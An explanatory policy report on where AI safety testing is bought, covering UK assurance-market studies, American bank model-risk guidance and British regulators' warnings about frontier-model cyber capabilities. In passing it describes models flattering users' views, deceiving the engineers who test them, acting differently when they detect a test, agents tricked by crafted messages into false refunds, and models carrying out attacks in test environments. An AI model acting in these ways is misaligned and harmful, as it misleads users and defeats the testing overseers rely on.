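# Why AI safety testing concentrates in finance, healthcare and defence, and what it leaves uncovered

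## Why demand for AI testing gathers in a few sectors

AI assurance is the work of measuring, checking and communicating whether people can trust an AI system for its purpose. The firm that built or bought the system may do this work itself or pay an outsider to do it. The work includes accuracy trials, audits of a firm's procedures, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and monitoring after launch. Banks, hospitals, medical device makers and armed forces face more formal demands for assurance than companies that offer chatbots to the public or most companies that train AI models. The reasons for this matter to safety because the same capable models are now used in all of these places, and a fault in a model is present wherever it is used.

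A developer is the company that trains a model, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a bank or a hospital. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A regulated sector is one where a standing authority can license, inspect, approve or sanction firms or products.

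### One model in five places

Testers can examine a finished product or the model inside it, but passing one test is weak evidence of passing the other. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a 2025 pilot in which the foundation, a non-profit arm of a Singapore government agency, paired organisations that had built generative AI products with specialist testing firms. The foundation gave two reasons why a good model does not guarantee a good product. First, the acceptable error rate depends on where the product is used, and a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk can. Second, a product connects the model to databases, older software and office procedures, and any of those connections can fail. The pilot's rules therefore required testers to examine the application and not only the model.

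A bank that tests a loan assistant on loan applications learns almost nothing about whether the same model would mislead the engineers who test it or help someone make a weapon. Those are properties of the model, and a test of one use will usually miss them.

The same frontier model could be used in five settings: by a bank to help decide who gets a loan, by a hospital to read a scan, by an armed force to propose targets, by a start-up to offer the public a wellbeing chat, and by the company that trained it to write code and run experiments for the next model. If the model tends to agree with whatever its user already seems to think, all five settings have the same fault. At the bank, the model presents a loan officer's hunch as analysis. In the wellbeing chat, it may confirm a despairing user's view of their own life, with nobody else present. For each setting, the questions are who must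 test for the fault, what a regulator can do if they don't, and whether the required test would cover the model itself or only that use of it.

Demand for AI testing depends partly on the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary of what a regulator may oversee. A start-up may stay outside a medical regulator's perimeter as long as it never promises to treat an illness. Rewriting a product description to avoid regulation, or changing the product's owner or location while doing much the same thing, is called regulatory arbitrage. Rules can also have effects beyond the firms they bind, called spillovers. If rules lead a hospital to require better test records from an AI developer, and the developer then keeps such records for every customer, the users of a start-up supplied by the same developer benefit from rules that never applied to the start-up.

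### The British market study

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), provides the fullest evidence on who pays for AI assurance. It draws on four pieces of research. The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the size of the market. Another consultancy, DG Cities, surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviewed 30 senior people in financial services, recruitment, and connected and autonomous vehicles. A third firm ran focus groups with 35 members of the public.

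DSIT concluded that demand appears most developed in sectors that are highly sensitive to risk and where assurance is already part of how firms operate. The main customers of specialist assurance firms include financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. Defence is missing from both that list and the interviews, so the study provides no evidence that armed forces buy a lot of testing. The study also does not break down spending by sector. Its finding about demand is a judgement based on suppliers' accounts and interviews, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

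The economists estimate that 524 firms sell AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,600 employees and £1.01 billion a year in gross value added (the value of what they produce, less what they buy in). Only 84 of these firms specialise in assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are businesses that adopted AI and do the work in-house. DSIT describes the developers as key consumers of assurance as well as its largest group of suppliers, so demand does not come only from banks and drug companies. A good deal of AI testing evidently goes on inside and between the firms that make AI. People in the focus groups did not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit to make.

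The survey also asked which methods business leaders recognised. In 2024, 98% were familiar with risk assessment, and 94% each with performance testing and compliance audits. Fewer knew of bias audits (62%) and conformity assessments (61%), which check a product against a standard. Only 37% knew of model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits, and 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures. Managers who recognise a method may never have commissioned it for an AI system. Still, the least-known methods are ones that developers use on models, while the best-known are ordinary business practice. British managers in 2024 seem to have known roughly how to check a use of AI but much less about checking a model. Familiarity with red teaming has probably risen since.

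In the survey reported in *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024), only 44% of leaders felt comfortable showing that their AI complied with British regulation. People in media, marketing and public relations were the least comfortable, while those in medicine and manufacturing were more comfortable. Houghton and King suggested this might be because medicine is heavily regulated and its AI tools are more mature. Only 10% of financial services respondents used the term "assurance", against 21% in manufacturing. Banks preferred "AI risk management", which one interviewee said "feels hugely right to us as a bank". Several finance respondents wanted to fold AI into their existing risk processes. A count of assurance contracts would miss much of that work, so the market figures may understate how much testing banks do.

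DSIT responded by trying to improve the supply of testing. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) identified four obstacles for independent testers: uncertain quality, scarce skills, poor access to information about the systems under test, and too little joint research. No organisation accredited by the national accreditation service was issuing certificates of competence in AI assurance, and a World Privacy Forum review suggested that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may rely on measures that could cause harm. DSIT considered certifying test procedures or accrediting testing firms, but judged the market too young for either. It chose to build a profession first, with a code of ethics and a skills framework, and added an £11 million fund for new testing methods. The consortium that will write the code started work in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the professional body for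 computing. The code will be voluntary, and the plan does not require banks, chatbot companies or developers to buy tests.

The roadmap also put the market's potential in 2035 at £18.8 billion, nearly three times the £6.53 billion in the study from ten months earlier. The smaller figure projects recent growth forward with many of today's barriers still in place, while the larger one assumes that barriers to AI adoption come down, so the increase doesn't show that demand surged. DSIT's counts of firms also vary, from 524 companies in the roadmap's foreword to 161 assurance firms in its introduction, which is a reason for some caution about any single figure for this market.

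### Who has bought testing since 2024

Later evidence is patchier, and much of it comes from organisations with a commercial interest. BSI, the British standards body, which sells AI testing, found in 2025 that large and regulated organisations were ahead in AI governance. In a June 2026 statement, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the technology trade association techUK described growing demand for independent checks in defence, financial services, health and social care, justice and education. It said investors, insurers and procurement teams had also begun to ask for evidence. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, is running live tests of AI with a second group of firms and expects to finish by the end of the year (FCA, 2026).

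Finance, healthcare and defence account for a larger share of AI testing than other sectors, but the market is small. *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, by Jacob Pratt of Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, describes a March 2026 workshop at a standards summit in Glasgow. It reports that demand for outside assurance was low and that 52% of attendees named this as one of the field's biggest gaps. Customers asked least for monitoring after deployment, which is odd for regulated sectors, given how much a model's behaviour can depend on what users do with it after launch.

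Singapore's programme offers the closest thing to a list of named buyers. AI Verify Foundation lists 17 applications in the 2025 pilot. Five served banking, investment or money-laundering detection, and three belonged to health bodies or a drug company. The other nine included a fact-checker, a job-candidate screening tool and a coding assistant. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. Of the latest 13, only three or four came from finance or medicine, depending on whether an accounting app counts. Three dealt with hiring or careers, and one was a chatbot that offers early emotional support to children and young people, similar to the wellbeing chat described above.

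Participation was voluntary and the numbers are tiny, so the shift from eight in 17 to three or four in 13 may be chance. But companies outside the regulated sectors did take part, which shows that they will submit to testing when someone sets it up for them, and that an inability to test their products is not what keeps most of them away.

### Competing explanations

Demand for AI testing may partly follow AI use. The consultancy Technopolis and IFF Research surveyed 3,500 British businesses for the government in early 2025 and found that 16% used AI, with adoption more common in information and communication, finance and real estate, and business services. By June 2026 the share in information and communication had reached 58%, according to official statistics reported by The Next Web. Use can explain the demand from banks and from software developers that buy assurance. It explains less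 well the demand from life sciences and pharmaceuticals, which Technopolis does not single out for higher adoption.

Six other explanations are based on what firms could lose, what the law requires of them and what they are equipped to do. They lead to different predictions for the five places.

| Explanation | Heavier testing expected | Lighter testing expected |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | Targeting, the scan, the developer's own use, and the chat when a user is in crisis | The loan |
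| Existing legal powers | The loan and the scan | The chat and the developer's own use |
| Harm that people can measure and trace | The loan, through defaults, and the scan, through later diagnoses | The chat, targeting and the developer's own use |
| Liability | The loan and the scan, and the chat if courts accept such claims | Targeting and the developer's own use |
| Staff already trained to validate | The bank, the hospital's suppliers, the armed force and the developer | The chat |
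| Buyers with bargaining power | The bank, the hospital and the armed force | The chat, and the developer's own use, which has no buyer |

In nearly every row, the loan and the scan are on the heavier side. The financial and pharmaceutical customers DSIT identifies are therefore consistent with almost any of these explanations, so they don't help us choose between them. Cases that combine great danger with little law, or a new law with no tradition of testing, are more useful. On the whole, those cases support the explanation based on legal powers, together with the trained staff that certain industries have because of those powers.

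High stakes shape how much testing people think AI should get, but stakes alone do not reliably create demand for it. Participants in the UK government's 2022 *Industry Temperature Check* wanted light checks for low-risk uses and a combination of methods for high-risk ones. In British defence, where mistakes can kill, techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* reports that confusion over what is on offer, cultural barriers, lack of money and slow procurement hold back demand. Pratt considers outside testing perhaps most critical for frontier models, because of risks such as help with biological or chemical weapons, but still reports weak demand across the field.

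The case for legal powers rests partly on hiring, which, unlike banking, has no standing licensing authority. Assurance providers interviewed by the UK's digital regulators for DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) described a noticeable shift towards foreign law as a source of business. They named the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias in AI, which requires audits of automated hiring tools. After New York required these audits, customers for them appeared in a field with little history of such testing. Interviewees for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) said firms have too little incentive to pay for assurance without regulation and liability, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. At the Glasgow workshop, legislation was the most popular remedy for low demand, chosen by 46% of 76 respondents. Many of these people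 earn their living from assurance and would gain from a legal duty to buy it, so their testimony deserves somewhat less weight.

There is also evidence against the legal account. Many of the providers the regulators interviewed said that customers came to them mainly to protect their reputation, and DSIT's own economic analysis also found this to be the main motive. Companies also sometimes adopt safety measures before the law requires them. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of the three-point seatbelt, which a Volvo engineer designed in 1959, six years before British law required carmakers to fit belts, and which Volvo let competitors copy. But reputation does not explain well why demand concentrates in a few sectors. Retailers and media companies also have reputations to protect, and media managers were the least comfortable of all in the DSIT survey.

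The availability of good measures seems to affect what firms test more than which firms test. A bank eventually learns which borrowers default, and a hospital can compare a scan with a later diagnosis, but a wellbeing company has no comparable record of whether it relieved or worsened distress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability do not exist. This shortage of good measures has not kept banks out of the assurance market. Finance remains one of its largest customers, even though fairness and bias were the main AI worries of the finance leaders in Houghton and King's interviews.

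The effect of liability is harder to isolate. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* (2026) lists liability, regulation and market expectations as drivers of demand but doesn't rank them. A patient can sue a hospital and a borrower can complain about a bank, but regulators can also act in both sectors, so the two pressures nearly always occur together. Insurance might separate them, since an insurer can require tests where no regulator does. But Partnership on AI thinks insurers can't do this until the assurance industry is more developed, and it expects their policies to cover mainly legal liability, leaving other AI risks uncovered.

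Bargaining power best explains the wellbeing chat. Participants in DSIT's focus groups judged technology by brand, word of mouth and quality marks, and the department concluded that companies cannot clearly tell from consumers' purchases which risks to reduce. A hospital or bank, however, can require testing in a contract. Some assurance providers told the DRCF that they use contracts to secure access to systems, after finding access especially difficult when an outside developer had supplied the AI. It is less clear that a deployer could get such terms from one of the few companies that train frontier models, and the DRCF gives no example. A large customer may be able to have its own application tested without getting access to the underlying model.

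Staff skills also seem to matter. Before Britain's law on automated vehicles was in place, carmakers interviewed by DSIT already knew about AI assurance because they tested vehicles for safety. Businesses without such experience struggle. In *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*, a survey by the British regulators in the DRCF, about 29% named technical skills as a main hurdle, and the smallest firms lagged on governance. Funding plays some part too, since techUK's *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025) found health and defence better funded for AI pilots than education and justice.

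Many banks have staff who list, validate and monitor quantitative models, a practice known as model risk management, because supervisors spent years asking for it. If banks test AI because they have these staff, their testing is therefore largely a delayed effect of regulation. The staff and legal explanations make different predictions only when a regulator withdraws a requirement. Banks should then keep testing for some time if habit and expertise matter in their own right, but cut back fairly soon if the law is the main reason they test.

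## American banks and the rules for checking their models

In April 2026 American regulators withdrew the guidance that had shaped model testing in banks for 15 years. Under the replacement, they expect less of smaller banks, and generative AI is not covered. The change is an early, imperfect chance to see whether banks test their models out of habit or because regulators make them. It also somewhat weakens the idea that banking is the strictest sector in which to use AI.

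Three federal agencies jointly issued the new guidance: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; the Federal Reserve, the central bank; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. All three employ examiners, who inspect a bank's records and practices and can press its managers to make changes. Much of what banks do about models comes from that pressure rather than from any statute on AI.

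### How a bank checks a model

The OCC and the Federal Reserve first issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The agencies later added a booklet for examiners and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the new guidance, rescinded all of these, along with a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

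The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) keeps the basic steps. They are easiest to follow with the example of a hypothetical bank that uses a statistical model to predict how many of its personal loans will default.

The bank records the model in an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail on each to understand its risks. It then ranks the model by importance, which the agencies call materiality. Materiality depends on how much of the bank's business relies on the model's output and what the output is for. A model that prices a large loan portfolio ranks high, as does one the bank needs to meet a regulatory requirement. If a model ranks low, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and notice if people start using it for something more important.

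Reviewers then examine the model's design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests its builders ran. At the invented bank, they might ask whether the builders used only loans from prosperous years. Some machine learning models have no theory that a reviewer can usefully inspect. For those, the agencies suggest comparing the model with others or using measures that help people interpret its output.

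Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Monitoring continues that comparison after launch, because a model that worked for one group of customers may fail when the bank's products or economic conditions change. Banks generally finish validating a model before they first use it. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or watching it more closely until validation is finished.

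All of this depends on what the agencies call effective challenge, which is criticism by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed. A validator whose bonus depends on the lending team's sales would not be independent enough, and a junior analyst whom everyone ignores would lack the standing.

### What 310 defaults can show

Suppose the invented bank's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans, or 200, will default within a year. At the end of the year, the bank counts 310 defaults, or 3.1%.

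Some difference is normal even when a model is right. If each loan has a 2% chance of default and borrowers default independently, the standard error, or typical size of chance variation, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, which is 14 loans. If the model is correct, the number of defaults should fall between about 172 and 228 in 95 years out of 100. The bank's count is 110 above the prediction, nearly eight standard errors. The probability of so many defaults by chance is below one in a trillion.

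The weak point in this calculation is that it assumes borrowers default independently. Borrowers who work in the same town or industry tend to get into trouble together. If the defaults of any two borrowers have a correlation of just 0.005, the standard error rises from 14 to about 100, and 310 defaults are no longer very surprising. So the bank can't tell from the count alone whether the model misestimated the risk of individual borrowers or missed a risk they all shared. But it knows that its forecast of losses was too low, and it has a specific question for its reviewers. It can recalibrate the model, rebuild it, or add a manual correction to the output while it investigates.

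Sample size also matters. With 100 loans, the bank would expect two defaults, and a third default would not show that the model was wrong. Outcomes analysis works well in consumer lending because banks make many similar loans, the model produces a numerical prediction in advance, and everyone can agree on whether a borrower has paid.

### Why the same check fails for an agent

Now suppose the bank uses an AI agent to handle customer complaints. The agent can read account records, write replies and issue refunds. It makes no forecast like the 2%, so the bank has no number to compare with the year's results. Whether the agent handled a complaint well is partly a matter of opinion. Complaints also vary far more than loans do, and the supplier may update the underlying model halfway through the year.

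The bank can still sample the agent's work. Reviewers might grade 1,000 cases and estimate an error rate, calculating its standard error much as for the loans. This is worth doing, but the result depends on the reviewers. A model that tends to agree with its users may score well when those users grade it.

Rare, expensive mistakes are harder to catch. If the agent makes no serious error in 1,000 representative trials, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 0.3%. An agent that handles a million cases a year could still make up to 3,000 serious errors. To lower that upper limit to 30 a year, the bank would need about 100,000 trials without a serious error, and someone competent would have to check each one.

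Even this assumes that next year's cases will resemble the trials, and fraudsters will try to make them different. Someone who finds a message that gets the agent to pay a false refund can send it again from many accounts, and an error rate measured on ordinary customers is a poor guide to how often that will work. The bank therefore has to limit what the agent can do, for example by capping refunds, as well as measure its performance.

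### The April 2026 replacement

SR 26-2 defines a model more narrowly than its predecessor did. A model is now a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition did not require complexity. The agencies also exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without such theory behind it.

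The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has unusually many or unusually complex models, or that does business outside ordinary community banking. The OCC had already begun to relax its demands on small banks in 2025, when it told them that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

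A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow SR 26-2. The agencies cite general rules they already had on the status of guidance. They can still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner can't fault the invented bank simply for having an incomplete inventory, but could act if the bank lost a great deal of money on loans because nobody had checked the model.

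The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, explaining in a footnote that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so a machine learning model that predicts defaults is subject to all the steps.

If the invented bank replaced its statistical model with a language model that read each application and estimated the risk, the exclusion would put the new model outside SR 26-2. The decision, the customers and the possible losses would be the same, but the bank would have less detailed guidance on how to check a method that is less well understood. The agencies' reasoning has some merit, because a checklist for language models written in 2024 would have aged badly. But rapid change is also a reason to check models more often, and principles such as independent review still apply when the models change.

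The same footnote contains a partial answer, which is that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Chris Stanley (2026) argued in an opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, that the difficulty of writing definitive guidance does not relieve banks of their duty to face the risks. Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools for making sure that AI systems operate safely. Both are right about the law, but a general duty to manage risk leaves each bank to decide what counts as adequate testing of a language model, and its examiner to decide whether to object.

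In April the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". The request, which would collect views without imposing any requirements, would cover model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular.

### Examiners with more questions and less leverage

By June 2026, examiners had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited a Reuters report. Pete Schroeder reported for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) that examiners wanted to know how banks used advanced models, what limits they set and how they monitored them. Regulators' concerns included cyberattacks and financial stability, which are much broader than the accuracy of one bank's loan decisions.

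In April, the regulators withdrew some of their written guidance on checking models but kept their visits to banks and their underlying powers. A bank that kept its validation team over the summer may have done so because the team was useful, or because managers expected an examiner to ask about it. This makes it hard to tell from the April change why banks test their models.

State regulators went further in writing down what examiners might ask. Carter Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. Most state-supervised banks are small, so the playbook applies largely to banks that the federal agencies had just told to expect little from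 SR 26-2. The OCC's choices still affect most bank assets, because banks in the federal system hold 67% of them, or $16.7 trillion (OCC, 2026).

In August the OCC and the FDIC restricted their own use of warnings and enforcement actions, as Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reported. The agencies wanted examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to process and documentation. That may spare banks some pointless paperwork, but model risk management is mostly process and documentation. Banks keep inventories, validation reports and records of who objected to what so that they can find faults before they lose money. Examiners who must show a material financial risk may have to wait until a fault is expensive before they can act on it.

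In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to scrap the new limits on bank examiners. The senator warned that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), which partly fills the gap left in April. It is a framework for examiners who look at how banks use AI in everyday business, including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. An executive order of September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for artificial intelligence, so the title does not refer to a higher level of capability. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers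 the others.

The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Two components, human review and cybersecurity, appear under two pillars each.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
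| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Governance and accountability; human review; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from a failure | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
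| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use of AI by those consequences, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules and can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. SR 26-2 would not count software that only follows fixed rules as a model, so the framework is more sensible on this point.

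To help examiners apply the principle, the OCC includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors a bank might weigh when classifying a use, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how much the decision affects customers, how sensitive the data is, how well anyone can explain the output, and what the system has permission to access. The complaints agent would probably rank higher on these factors than a system that summarised the same complaints for a manager, even if both used the same model.

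Under the framework, human review is a matter of degree. A person may approve each output before the bank uses it, or may watch the system and intervene when something goes wrong. Watching counts only if the person can stop the system in practice. For the refund agent, the supervisor would have to be able to halt payments before the money left the bank.

Several provisions address how agents differ from loan models. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks when a system's answers vary, when it changes quickly, or when an outside company keeps updating it. They may monitor average performance and also watch for rare events that could cause serious harm. For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may test how it would suspend the system and carry on without it. Contingency plans may also cover other people's agents that reach the bank through its ordinary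 channels, such as a customer's assistant that logs in to move money.

The framework also lets the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests depend on how much a use matters. The OCC sets out what an examiner might consider, but leaves the bank to decide what to do. The framework sets no pass mark, and no minimum number of trials for an agent that can move money.

The framework has even less legal force than SR 26-2. It creates no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Banks are not even expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to decide separately how much AI risk they will accept. Schroeder nevertheless notes that banks typically comply closely with this sort of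 guidance. A bank that knows its examiner has read the framework will probably prepare for questions about it. The effect on large banks could be considerable, but it depends on examiners asking those questions, and the August limits reduce what examiners can do about a poor answer.

The framework is weakest where a bank uses one model for many purposes. SR 26-2 describes it as sound practice to assess model risk in aggregate as well as one model at a time, because a shared method or data source could make several models fail together. The OCC's November framework expressly avoids implying that banks must aggregate AI risks. Language models make this problem worse, because a bank might use one developer's model to draft letters, summarise complaints, check documents and write software. If the bank classifies each use separately, its inventory could contain 40 low-risk entries but omit the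 large risk of a fault affecting all of them at once. The OCC lists links between systems as a factor in classification and suggests that internal reports may cover concentrations, so an examiner has grounds to raise the subject.

### What a bank can learn about a model it rents

Few banks train their own frontier models. They rent access from a developer, or buy software from a company that rents it. SR 26-2 excludes generative models, but its principles for models bought from vendors are still useful. The agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data, validate the model, and monitor its results.

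A bank that rents a language model can do the second half of this reasonably well. It can try the model on the bank's past cases, attack its own application to find weaknesses, record every output, repeat a fixed set of tests whenever the developer releases a new version, and compare two developers' models on the same task. These methods can produce good evidence about whether the model is fit for a particular job at the bank.

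The first half is much harder because the bank usually can't inspect the model's training data or inner workings, or rerun the developer's safety tests under the same conditions. It has to rely on what the developer publishes or agrees to disclose. If the model behaved differently whenever it detected a test, the bank might miss this in its trials, and its validators have little training in how to look for it.

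Proposed guidance on outside suppliers may lower expectations further. In September 2026 the three agencies and the regulator of credit unions, which are customer-owned lenders, proposed replacing their 2023 guidance. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes the draft as a move away from detailed procedure towards material financial risk. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities. But if a financial technology company can't share certain information or allow site visits, the bank could decide that other factors compensate. Examiners would give weight to the bank's reasonable judgement. Banks could also skip detailed inventories of suppliers that pose little risk.

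The proposal would help young companies without a long record. It could also make it easier for a bank to accept a developer's refusal to answer questions. The agencies took comments until 16 November, and the 2023 guidance stays in place until they finish the new version. Like the other documents, the final guidance would be non-binding.

Under the proposal, the agencies would recognise arrangements in which banks assess suppliers together, join a standards body or rely on outside auditors. This might give banks more bargaining power. A single bank is unlikely to get a large AI developer to open its test records, but 50 banks making the same demands might succeed. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a report on managing outside suppliers, similarly recommends that regulators support efforts to set standards and certify suppliers.

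### Whether the developer has to test

None of these documents requires an AI developer to test its model. SR 26-2, the OCC framework and the vendor proposal are addressed to banks or their examiners, and are not enforceable even against banks. A developer has a duty to test only if it signs a contract that requires it. The documents also do not cover lenders without a bank charter, such as many mortgage companies.

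Regulators have one route to suppliers, the Bank Service Company Act, under which the OCC examines certain services that other companies provide to banks, often together with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The trade groups' report lists the Act among its longer-term considerations, as a possible tool for holding vendors accountable. If regulators applied the Act to an AI developer, they would most naturally check whether the service the bank receives is secure, whether it stays available and whether the developer warns customers of changes. They would have to stretch the Act a long way to examine whether the same model could help someone build a weapon or would deceive the engineers who train it. Those dangers would exist even if no bank used the model, and a bank examiner has neither a clear mandate nor the right staff to look for them.

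## British financial regulators and the threat from frontier models

The American guidance on model risk covers AI that a bank uses itself. British regulators have also had to consider AI that others may use against a bank, and in May 2026 they warned the whole financial sector about it. Britain has no general AI law and leaves AI to its existing regulators, each within its own field. Its banks are therefore a good test of what this sector-led approach can do about a danger that starts in the model.

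### The law promised in 2024

The sector-led approach dates from a 2023 white paper, in which a Conservative government asked regulators to apply a few common principles, such as safety and fairness, using their existing powers. Labour then won the 2024 election, having promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in softer terms that July in the King's Speech, which set out its legislative plans. Such a law would have been an exception to the sector-led approach, because developers would have had duties for their models however they were later used.

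More than two years later, Britain still has no such law. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the country lacks a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps. For example, the state has no legal right of access to models and no power to halt a release, and developers are not required to report incidents.

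The government tests frontier models through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and often examines models before their release. But it is not a regulator, and developers give it access voluntarily, whereas a bank supervisor doesn't have to negotiate for permission to look at a bank's records. The committee pointed out that the voluntary arrangement guarantees neither early access nor any action when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. In October, the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the AI companies and the US government to keep AISI's early access (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). It succeeded, and AISI was by then evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

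### The warning of May 2026

The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury judged in their *joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber operations, and work faster, at lower cost and on a larger scale. They expected the risk to grow with each more advanced model, and firms that had neglected basic security to be the most exposed.

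The regulators asked boards to understand the threat from frontier models well enough to direct spending, including on old systems that suppliers no longer support. They said firms should be able to find, rank and repair software flaws faster and in larger numbers, and should know which outside software they depend on, including open-source code. Firms should also restrict access to networks and data, consider automated defences that can act as fast as automated attacks, and be ready to recover quickly.

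Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was more cautious about the threat in his July letter to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026). He wrote that frontier models had planned and carried out attacks on their own in test environments, but that this did not show they could reliably succeed against a well-defended bank. The models were also expensive to run at scale, he added, and developers allowed only trusted partners to use the most powerful versions. Bailey warned against assuming that these limits would last. He expected these abilities to spread, including to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which have far weaker safeguards.

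The authorities said in a footnote to the joint statement that they did not intend to introduce new expectations, so a bank had the same formal duties in June as in April. But the rules on operational resilience allow those duties to grow. A firm must identify its important services, such as payments, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and be able to stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Bailey told the committee that frontier AI raises the bar for what counts as severe but plausible. As models improve, a bank has to prepare for worse attacks even though the rule has not changed. This gives British supervisors a stronger basis for acting than American bank examiners have.

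Bailey also described how frontier models could disrupt banks without an attack. He noted that Anthropic claimed its Mythos model had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by 22 May. Banks and their suppliers have to assess such findings and install fixes, and any fix can break something. If one in 100 system changes causes an outage, a bank that makes 50 changes a month will have an outage about every two months. If it has to make 500 a month, it will have about five outages a month. Several banks might also install the same faulty fix in the same week.

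### Sharing notes and rehearsing attacks

Firms use a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum to tell the Bank of England how they are using these models for defence. In September the Bank published some of the themes from the forum in its *Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with the "harness", meaning the tools, data and controls that surround a model. One lesson was that access to a powerful model does not by itself give a bank a working defence. The Bank said it was not setting expectations or giving guidance. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank co-chairs with the trade body UK Finance, had issued its own guidance to firms in June.

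Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the Bank was also working to include AI scenarios in several kinds of cyber and operational test, including the system-wide cyber stress tests, in which firms work through an imagined attack. He thought these tests should now give more weight to attacks that disrupt many firms at once and to failures that spread through shared suppliers. He did not say when the first test with a frontier AI scenario would take place. The Bank was also considering whether the most critical systems need stronger means of recovery, such as a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service while a bank rebuilds.

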